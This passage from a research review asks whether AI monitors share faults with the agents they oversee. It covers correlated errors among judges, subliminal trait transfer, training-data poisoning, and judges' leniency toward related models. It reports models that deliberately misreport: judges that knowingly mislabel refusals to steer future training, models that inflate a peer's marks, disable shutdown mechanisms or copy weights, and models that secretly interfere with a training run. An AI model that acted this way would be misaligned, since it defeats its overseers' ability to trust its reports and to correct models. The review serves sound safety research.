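independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%.

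Kohli also tested whether the judges' errors overlap because some items are hard, using disagreement among the 100 people as the measure of difficulty. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average φ was only 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the overlap. Some items may be hard for models but easy for people, and this test would not detect them. The judges also shared a bias towards reporting a contradiction where people saw none, which accounted for about half of their errors on the 51 items.

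Studies of other panels have measured how much using judges from different model families reduces shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten open models, which were worth about 3.5 independent judges. On one of its datasets, the correlation was 0.19 higher between judges from the same family than between other judges, the same gap as in *SynthAVE*. In all these panels, models from different families still shared many errors.

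### Forecasts by three developers' models

The highest correlations between models' errors come from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a yes on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation. Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

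The method exaggerates the overlap. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so the errors of any two models contain the same outcome. If half the questions resolved as yes, and two models picked their probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.25, independently of each other and of the question, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8. A figure near 0.8 therefore cannot by itself prove that models reason alike. The real models forecast much better than random, so the example does not show how much of their correlation is artificial. Spiro compares the models' correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if that research calculated errors in the same way.

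Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared fault. Two monitors with a similar shared bias, such as one towards assuming that the user had consented, would tend to approve the same commands.

### Wrong answer keys and ageing models

When a test's official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to have made the same mistake. This happens more often with accurate models, so it could create a false trend in which more accurate models seem to share more of their errors. Suppose that 3% of the official answers in a test with four options are wrong, and that two models' real mistakes are unrelated. Two models that are right 60% of the time would then give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that are right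 90% of the time, the figure would be 73%.

The 3% is invented, and this effect cannot explain the high agreement between models of modest accuracy. But it might explain part of the rise with accuracy that both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report. Nogueira and colleagues ran the models' programs, so they did not depend on an answer key of this kind, and they found the opposite trend. Weaker models had more failures in common than stronger ones, which failed in more distinctive ways. The least correlated pair included the strongest of the twelve models and had a third of the overlap score of the most correlated pair of weak models. Code may also differ from exam questions in other ways, so the effect of accuracy on overlap remains unsettled.

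It is also unclear whether these trends hold for current models. Spiro and the two 2025 studies used models that are now well behind the best. Ron and colleagues used newer agents, but none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening failed any of a million tests, so there were no errors to compare with those of other programs. As models improve, researchers need harder tests to measure overlap, and the few errors that remain on an old test are more likely to be errors in the test itself.

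### Overlap between monitors

Hardly any of this evidence concerns monitors that miss misconduct. A model that gets an exam question wrong lacks some knowledge or reasons incorrectly. A monitor may know all the relevant facts and still misjudge what the user agreed to, or overlook one harmful command in a long transcript. So two models that make similar mistakes in chemistry will not necessarily make similar mistakes about what a user agreed to.

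Measuring shared errors directly requires cases in which someone knows for certain whether the agent misbehaved. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests models as misbehaviour monitors, describes the lack of cases with fully verifiable labels as a central difficulty. In a rare direct measurement, Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) found that monitors relying on the same false evidence about a payment erred together, regardless of model family. This supports Clymer and colleagues' warning about shared inputs.

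Researchers have not yet published a comparable measurement for monitors that read a coding agent's commands. A developer could plant commands that the monitors should flag and measure how often two monitors miss the same ones through honest error. Many of the planted commands would need to be subtle, because obvious ones that both monitors catch don't show whether their misses overlap.

### Choosing a second monitor

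Until such measurements exist, the figures from judges can give a rough idea of how to choose a second monitor. Suppose a developer's first monitor misses 5% of misconduct. The table applies the joint-failure formula to four possible second monitors. The correlations in the first two rows come from *SynthAVE*, and the other numbers are invented.

| Second monitor | Its own miss rate | φ with the first monitor | Share that both miss |
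|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally good | 5% | 0.53 | 2.8% |
| Different family, equally good | 5% | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Different family, much weaker | 30% | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| Different family, much weaker, unrelated errors | 30% | 0 | 1.5% |

Choosing a second monitor from another family reduces joint misses by about a third, but they are still more than seven times as common as they would be if the two monitors' errors were independent. In this example, a much weaker monitor makes different errors from the first but misses so much that it is a worse choice than a monitor from another family that is as good as the first. To be the better choice, the weaker monitor would need a φ with the first below about 0.04, which is lower than any average correlation in these studies.

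Greater accuracy can be worth having even if the monitors' errors overlap more. If each monitor improved until it missed only 2% of misconduct, and φ rose from 0.34 to 0.5, the share of misconduct that both miss would fall from 1.9% to about 1%. However, the second monitor would catch only about half of what the first missed, down from nearly two-thirds.

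## Experiments on traits passed through shared weights and training data

The overlaps measured so far concern unintentional misses. To assess the risk of deliberate ones, a developer needs to know whether an inclination, such as a willingness to hide misconduct, can pass from one model to another. In 2025 researchers showed that a model can pick up another model's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits. Researchers still disagree about how closely related the two models must be for this to happen.

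### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. The standard experiment uses two copies of one model. The researchers give the first copy, the teacher, instructions saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instructions. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal, with the question worded fifty ways.

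When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE on the version published in *Nature*. A student whose teacher had no favourite animal named the owl 12% of the time. Students also picked up harmful traits this way. Those trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

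The lists work because a teacher that loves owls writes some numbers slightly more often. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the effect these frequencies explain by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. In Pythia, a family of small open models, students trained on the random draws kept between 40% and 92% of the effect. In OLMo, another open family, they kept between 5% and 36%, so the order of the numbers probably matters more there. A filter that searches for words about owls would miss both the frequencies and the order.

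Ordinary sentences can also pass on a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins named the dolphin 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. For owls, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect often varies this much between traits.

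### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that gives shared starting weights a special role. In simplified form, suppose that a teacher and a student start from identical weights, and that training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

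dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs. It moves at least slightly towards the teacher unless both models give the same outputs on those inputs.

The proof needs the shared starting weights because otherwise the two models' outputs would differ mostly for reasons unrelated to d. It covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets the theorem as a local statement, which does not guarantee that long training keeps moving the student the same way once the teacher is far from the starting point. The theorem does not determine how much of a particular trait the student acquires. It gives a condition under which traits tend to pass, but does not rule out their passing between models that started from different weights.

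*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens after the first step. It repeats one of the original experiments with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns the digits. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

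About 78% of the training steps pointed towards better digit recognition, though only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. Small changes mostly in one direction can therefore add up over long training, at least in a network this small.

### The dispute over fine-tuning methods

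Many of the experiments on open language models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a layer's original weights W₀ alone and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α scales the addition, and the rank r limits the number of directions in which training can change the layer. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and has no such limit.

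Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks. Subliminal learning was weak at very low ranks, strongest at middle ranks and weak again at high ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

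Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the weak results at low ranks to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but the lowest ranks needed a much larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one only 3%. Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference strongly when the researchers supplied 500,000 different lists, but repeating 10,000 lists up to forty times worked much less well. Tang and colleagues independently found the effect under full fine-tuning in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

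LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Needing more data without LoRA gives developers little protection, because companies that distil one model into another usually have plenty. However, Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, and every list came from a single teacher. A company would choose the learning rate for the quality of the finished model and would mix the teacher's outputs with much other text. A full fine-tune under those conditions would show whether the effect matters in practice.

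Nief and colleagues' other main finding, which has received less scrutiny, is that their students usually showed the trait only under the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used in training. One student's answer was the wolf 50% of the time under its training prompt and 13% of the time with no system prompt. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the training prompt, so their results don't show whether the trait depends on it. An inherited trait might therefore disappear under a monitor's own instructions, but those instructions might also bring out a trait that the developer never saw when testing the model under different ones.

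### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model, and others have had similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports six attempts to pass a preference for an animal between OLMo and Qwen models. The largest increase in how often the student named the animal was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and in four cases the rate fell. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights, because otherwise the two models don't connect the same preference with the same shift in their outputs.

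Tang and colleagues' results contradict that claim, although most of the effects they found between different models were small. They trained thousands of students and measured the probability of the animal's name directly, which can reveal shifts too small to show up in a few hundred answers. The table gives the share of students that ended with a higher probability than every control student, and the median gain among those students. If no trait had passed to the students, chance would rarely have put more than about 6% of them above all the controls.

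| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights and text, but not its order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: text and its order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: text only | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not text | 37% | 2.1 |
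| OLMo: text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights made a large difference in the Pythia models. They made almost none in the OLMo models, where models trained on the same text passed on slightly more of the preference. The tests of weights that can establish common descent therefore cover only part of what matters here. The preference also passed in both directions between Pythia and OLMo models, again with small gains. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability, and a company would not accept that damage.

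Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Companies often distil models this way because probabilities contain more information than text. Tang and colleagues had students write their own continuations of ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities at every position. A preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in 13 of these pairings the preference increased more than it did when the teacher was built on the student's own base model.

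Much of this transfer was direct, however. The probabilities covered every token, including animal names, so the student could learn that its teacher favoured the word "bear". In one pair of Pythia models, almost no transfer remained when the researchers excluded animal names from the training signal. A company that removes suspicious text from its distillation data may overlook these probabilities, because the text itself never mentions the trait.

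Written answers can also pass preferences from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Draganov and colleagues removed every reference to a teacher model's favoured subject, such as the United Kingdom, from its answers to everyday requests. Student models from other families still acquired the preference. Later investigators concluded that the answers kept faint traces of meaning, which people and AI judges could often find by reading them. The most likely explanation is that unrelated models can learn from a slant in a teacher's prose, though they learn little from its choice of numbers.

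### Traits closer to misconduct

A preference for owls is very different from a disposition to deceive. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes three of the original authors, tested traits that are harder to induce with an instruction. The team first trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teacher then produced number lists containing neither names nor French, and students trained on its probabilities for those numbers. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others, while their teachers did so on 95.5% and 0%. A student trained only on the numbers themselves reached 17% at best, and needed fifty times as many lists.

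In this case, a hidden trigger passed from one model to another through data that contained neither the trigger nor the response. In a second experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by tampering. Students trained on its number lists saw no chess in this training, but they tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of other teachers.

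Each student in these two experiments started from the same base model as its teacher. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass an improved ability to count letters from a Qwen model to a model from a different family, Nemotron, the student scored 9.5% and a control student 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on the task raised its score to 81%.

A student model may learn its teacher's fault even when the teacher's bad outputs are removed from the training data. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) reports an experiment that an AI research system designed and ran. The system trained a teacher to give unsafe advice about laboratory work, then kept only the answers that another model judged safe. A student from the same base model, trained only on those answers, gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 20.3% before this training and 18.3% for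 a student of an ordinary teacher. Unlike the number lists, these answers were about laboratory safety, so their content may have carried some of the teacher's carelessness past the filter.

A student can also acquire a trait other than its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's outputs changed the probabilities of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 tests, some answer other than the teacher's own gained most. This is limited evidence of transfer between traits, because with 30 answers and no transfer, the teacher's own answer would gain most only about 3% of the time, and it did so in 25% of the tests. The better evidence is that related answers gained more than unrelated ones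 in all 30 settings. Again, every student shared its teacher's starting weights.

If faults spread in the same way, a monitor trained on the outputs of an agent that hides failed tests might pick up a related habit, such as claiming to have checked code that it only skimmed. Testing the monitor for the agent's known fault would not reveal the related habit.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests cannot distinguish a student that has acquired a preference for owls from one in which the concept of owls is just easier to activate. In the second case, a monitor whose teacher was preoccupied with concealment might become more likely to mention concealment, which would be harmless and might even help. The chess experiment is stronger evidence that students acquire the trait itself, because its students cheated rather than just talking about cheating.

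### Poisoned text as a common cause

Two models can also acquire the same fault from the same documents, without either learning from the other. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of planted documents. About 250 documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

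If a fixed number of planted documents is enough to compromise a model, the attack does not get harder as models and their training sets grow, as it would if the attacker had to supply a fixed share of the text. A few hundred planted web pages in the training data of both an agent and its monitor could therefore make the monitor far more likely to be compromised when the agent is.

Companies filter their training data differently, so the same planted documents could affect one company's model but not another's. Suppose somebody plants 400 documents, and one company's filters remove a quarter of them while another's remove three-quarters. The first company would train on 300, enough to plant the behaviour in these experiments, and the second on 100, which would probably be too few. These numbers are invented, and no company publishes the figures an outsider would need to do this calculation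 for a real pair of models.

The planted behaviour was also very simple. The model produced nonsense when a particular phrase appeared. A monitor that did this would probably alert the staff, and a cautious system would block the command until somebody had looked at it. An attacker who wanted to help an agent would need the monitor to approve commands without any visible sign of a problem, and to keep doing so after the later training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Anthropic's announcement of the results left open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

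Later work suggests that searching for suspicious passages would not be a complete defence. The preferences in Draganov and colleagues' experiment survived filters designed to detect them. Feng and colleagues also describe work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who shifted a model's preferences solely by choosing which examples from an existing collection to train it on. Tang and colleagues note that this kind of transfer, too, worked across model families. These experiments involved later stages of training, where companies control their data more closely than they control web text.

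### From laboratory traits to hidden misconduct

None of these experiments tested whether a monitor can inherit a willingness to overlook an agent's misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues were interested in scheming and secret loyalties, but these are hard to elicit and measure reliably, so they studied simpler behaviours.

Their results give some reason to expect that such a disposition could pass between models with the same starting weights, since a conditional rule and an inclination to cheat both did. But their students inherited only part of what the teachers had, and answered in French only about a quarter of the time when the trigger appeared. The developer's planted commands would soon expose a monitor that hid misconduct at that rate, if they happened to contain its trigger. Consistent deception also takes skill, which a student would need to inherit or develop separately.

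The teachers' traits were also unusually strong. The chess teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game, and researchers told the owl teacher to think about owls all the time. A fault that arose by accident in an agent's training might affect each output much less, but it could affect far more outputs, since a company may distil an agent on millions of varied tasks.

A developer or research group could test the inference directly by training a teacher to overlook misconduct when it acts as a monitor, collecting its outputs on unrelated tasks, and training students on them. Only some of the students would share the teacher's starting weights. Control students would learn from an ordinary teacher. All the students would then review the same planted commands under a real monitor's instructions. With 1,000 commands, a miss rate of 10% would be easy to distinguish from one of 5%. The researchers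 would need several students of each kind, because similar students can differ widely. For example, the three students that learned the French rule from the teacher's probabilities applied it between 15% and 39% of the time.

If only the students with shared starting weights missed more than the controls, a developer could protect itself by building the monitor from a different base model. If the students without shared starting weights also missed more, the developer would also have to keep the agent's outputs out of the monitor's training data.

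### What each candidate could have inherited

The developer's older model finished training before the new agent existed, so it cannot have inherited a fault that first arose in the agent's training. It also cannot have been trained on poisoned documents that appeared after its data cutoff. But it may have passed traits to the agent if it generated some of the agent's training data, and the experiments suggest this is more likely if the two models started from the same weights.

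The small new model is the most at risk of the three of sharing the agent's faults. If the developer cut it down from the agent, it began with the agent's weights and could have inherited those faults without a hidden channel. If it started from separate weights, the theorem does not apply, but the developer probably trained it on a large volume of the agent's prose or on the agent's probabilities, and either can pass preferences between different models. Because the developer controls the training, it could train a second version with an older model as the teacher and compare the two versions on the same planted commands.

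The rival's model almost certainly has different starting weights, and the experiments with number lists suggest that this removes most of the effect. The protection is weaker if the rival trained on the agent's written answers, or if both companies trained on the same third model's output. Separate starting weights offer no protection against poisoned public text. The developer could ask the rival when it stopped collecting web text and how strictly it filtered the pages, which would at least show how much training text the two models are likely to share.

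## Experiments on models that judge related models

A monitor that shares ancestry with an agent may share the agent's faults. It may also judge the agent more leniently than it would judge an unrelated model. Researchers have tested for this leniency in several kinds of experiment, most of which used judges, models that score or compare other models' answers, rather than monitors that look for misconduct.

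### Three causes of leniency

A monitor might be lenient because the agent's writing is familiar. A language model gives high probability to text like its own, and it may treat easily predicted text as better or more trustworthy. The monitor would then miss some bad behavior unintentionally.

The monitor might also share the agent's standards. If training taught both models that a certain rule is unimportant, the monitor may not treat the agent's breach of it as worth reporting. Or the monitor may recognise the breach and approve it anyway because the action fits its own standards. This second kind of miss is deliberate, but the monitor would do the same for any agent that behaved that way.

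Finally, the monitor might mean to protect the agent itself, for example from retraining or shutdown. Only this is deliberate collusion.

Each cause needs a different remedy. If familiar writing makes a monitor less likely to flag an output, the developer could detect the effect with planted cases in the agent's own style and compensate by lowering the alarm threshold. Precise instructions may overcome a difference in standards. Neither remedy is reliable against a monitor that deliberately protects the agent and can recognise planted cases.

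### Judges and their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had models compare summaries of news articles. They found that models favoured their own summaries, and that this preference was linked to an ability to recognise their own writing. The finding raised the worry that a model used as a monitor might recognise its own work and approve it.

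A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by measuring bias as how far a judge's score for its own answer exceeds a gold judgement, used as a proxy for the answer's true quality.

This correction leaves another problem, which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out to measure. A judge that got a question wrong may also be bad at recognising the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competing answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model and asked the judge again. If s is the probability that the judge chooses the worse answer, the true self-preference is

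average of s(own worse answer) − s(another model's worse answer)

Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers to mathematics problems over right ones about 54% of the time. It chose other models' wrong answers over right ones about 34% of the time, so self-preference accounts for only about 20 of the 54 percentage points.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with 16 models. After this correction, only about a tenth of the self-preference measured by the older methods remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. In their repeat of the 2024 experiment on news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries a little under half the time and other models' worse summaries about two-thirds of the time. The samples were small, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were better.

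*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges, with no significant self-preference on any criterion after the researchers accounted for quality. Kimi K2.6 appeared to favour its own selections most, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly.

The remaining self-preference is not negligible, and larger models may have more of it. On a broad multiple-choice test, Roytburg and colleagues found a surplus of 3 percentage points for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 13 for one with 14 billion and 19 for one with 72 billion. Asking judges to reason before answering did not reliably reduce the effect. A developer who replaces a weak monitor with a stronger one to avoid unintentional misses might therefore get a monitor that is more lenient towards its own work.

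### Judges and their relatives

A monitor is more often related to the agent than identical to it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested related models using four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders. This produced 9,312 judgements, and no judge assessed its own answers.

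Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of its support, and the other three judges gave the same answers an average of 54.4%, a family preference of 7.6 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers is misleading, because the answers differed in quality. By that comparison, the Qwen judge favored its own family's answers by a wide margin and the Yi judge showed almost no preference for its own. But every judge tended to prefer Qwen's answers, because they were the best, and Yi's were the weakest.

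All four families showed such a preference, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, averaging 6.7. To check whether the preference reflected real differences in quality, two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. Accounting for their verdicts did not reduce the preference.

Familiarity seems to explain much of the preference. On average, judges assigned each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they assigned each token of an unrelated model's. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated preference for related models fell by 61%. They caution against reading the 61% as the share caused by familiarity, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. An experiment that varied how predictable answers were without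 changing their quality would settle the question.

The order of the answers affected the judges more than a preference for related models did. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the verdict changed in 55% of cases. They counted every such reversal as a tie, which may have hidden some of the preference for related models.

These results apply only indirectly to monitors. The judges were older open models choosing the better of two answers, whereas a monitor usually decides whether a single action is acceptable. A preference of 7 points is unlikely to make a monitor approve an obviously malicious command, but it could change a close decision, such as whether the user has consented to a deletion. Goel and colleagues found that judges can also favour models from other families that make similar errors, so choosing a monitor from another developer would not remove all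 such preferences.

### The effect of a name

Information about another model's identity may also influence a judge. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models agreed more with agents labelled as members of their own group and less with agents labelled as outsiders, even when the groups were only called Blue and Green. The outsider label reduced agreement more than the insider label increased it. The paper attributes the bias to the many examples in training text of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders, rather than to any motive in the model.

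A monitor may report fewer actions by a related model than by an unrelated one because it over-reports the unrelated model, rather than because it under-reports the related one. A developer can avoid part of the problem by removing model names from the text the monitor reads, although the agent's style may still reveal its model family.

### Protecting another model

A few experiments in 2026 gave models a reason to protect one another. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes one by computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. Seven models worked at a fictional AI company, where each had to grade another model or manage the files that contained it. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown, and the model had no instructions to prevent that.

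All seven models sometimes tried to prevent the other model's shutdown, a behaviour the researchers call peer preservation. Some inflated the other model's marks to keep it above the shutdown threshold, and some disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the model's weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the other model had been a good collaborator. Some models inflated the marks only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

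Inflating a mark to save another model is close to what a monitor does when it deliberately misses something, and these results are the most direct sign that current models will sometimes do it. The researchers do not know why the models did it, but their suggested explanations include role-play, imitation of training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. The models also had information that a bad mark would lead to shutdown, whereas a monitor reading a coding agent's commands would seldom have information about the consequences of its report.

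In the comparisons that Kahn describes, the researchers varied whether the two models had worked together well or badly, not whether they were related. Models protected trusted collaborators more strongly, but every model also gave some protection to peers with which it had a bad history. These comparisons do not show whether a Gemini monitor would protect a Gemini agent more than it would protect a Claude agent.

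*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) varied model family. The study placed five models in seven simulated workplaces and recorded how often each acted for another model's apparent benefit, for example by comforting it after an abusive code review or giving up computing time so the other model could finish its work. Each model had access to the other model's identity.

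Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for models of their own family than for others, while Grok 4.3 did less for its own. Averaged across settings, a model's treatment of its own family and of other models differed by up to 13 percentage points. In most transcripts, Claude did not mention the other model's identity. When the other model was also Claude, it admitted the bias 10% of the time and denied it 3% of the time, so reading a monitor's reasoning might not reveal favouritism.

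A model can be kind to another model without hiding its misconduct. Cassel and colleagues point out that a model that sees monitoring or shutdown as harm might have a motive to shield others from them. But they add that nobody has established a link between concern for other models and collusion. When they asked models to build experiments that might distress another model, some refused, raised concerns or added safeguards, but none secretly sabotaged the work. They also mention that OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, but say it is unclear whether concern for one another drove this.

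### The transcript-mislabelling case

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found judges that knowingly gave wrong labels. The judges read 18 transcripts in which an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused an instruction. The operator wanted help with experiments designed to distress AI models in ten of the transcripts, and help with a system for surveillance or political classification of citizens in the other eight. Each judge had to say whether the agent had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

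Before asking for the label, the researchers told each judge that it was a classifier in its developer's training process. In the standard version, they added that the developer would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. An accurate label would therefore help train those models not to refuse. Each judge gave 90 answers in each version.

| Judge | Wrong labels when accurate ones would discourage refusals | Wrong labels with no stated consequence |
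|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 39% |

In the standard version, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%, DeepSeek V4 12% and Kimi K2.6 14%.

Some of the errors with no stated consequence came from the question's loose wording, which let judges argue that an agent which refused a harmful order was complying with a higher rule. The wording doesn't explain the much higher error rates in the standard version, which used the same transcripts and question. In their written reasoning, the judges often acknowledged the refusal, then rejected the accurate label because of what it would teach future models. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would count against the behaviour, Opus 4.8's error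 rate fell to 3% and Mythos Preview's to 17%.

The Claude judges made fewer errors when the researchers specified that any refusal or delay, even for ethical reasons, counted as non-compliance. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 7% in the standard version, and the other Claude judges' rates fell to between 7% and 23%. Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label 92% of the time, but several other judges often refused to give any label. In another test, the researchers kept the looser question and added an option to decline. The Claude judges mostly declined, but they still gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of cases. A refusal to label is much safer for a developer than a false label, because staff can see the refusal and read the transcript themselves.

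The behaviour also appeared in longer tasks. Lynch and colleagues had models question an agent over many turns and then label its conduct. When an accurate label would have led to training against refusals, Opus 4.6 gave a wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, the models gave no wrong labels in 30 runs.

### Kinship or shared values

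The experiment did not vary kinship and values separately. The agent was always Claude Sonnet 4.6, so every Claude judge was a relative and every other judge came from a different developer. Lynch and colleagues also chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. They did not search as hard for subjects that might tempt GPT or Gemini, and they warn against using the results to rank developers.

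Shared standards seem to explain the results better than loyalty to the agent. If judges were protecting copies of themselves, Sonnet 4.6 should have been the most affected, since it was judging its own model. But the stated consequence raised its error rate by 43 percentage points, within the range of 40 to 58 for the other Claude judges. Judges were also willing to give the agent the unfavourable label when the consequence was reversed, which suggests they were defending the practice of refusing such instructions. A judge might still have been protecting its own values from retraining, and in some of its reasoning Opus 4.8 treated the label as a threat to future versions of itself.

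A developer would count these as deliberate misses whatever the judge's motive, because the judge noticed the refusal and reported the opposite. But the agent had openly refused a troubling order, which most people would not call misconduct, so the experiment does not show that a Claude monitor would hide theft or sabotage for selfish ends.

The danger is greater when an agent secretly interferes with work it considers wrong and its monitor agrees with it. In a separate simulation, Lynch and colleagues asked models to help with a training run that would weaken a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. Claude models also interfered in some runs, but always told the team. Gemini was responsible for most of the secret interference and Claude for most of the mislabelling, so the study did not show both behaviours in one model family.

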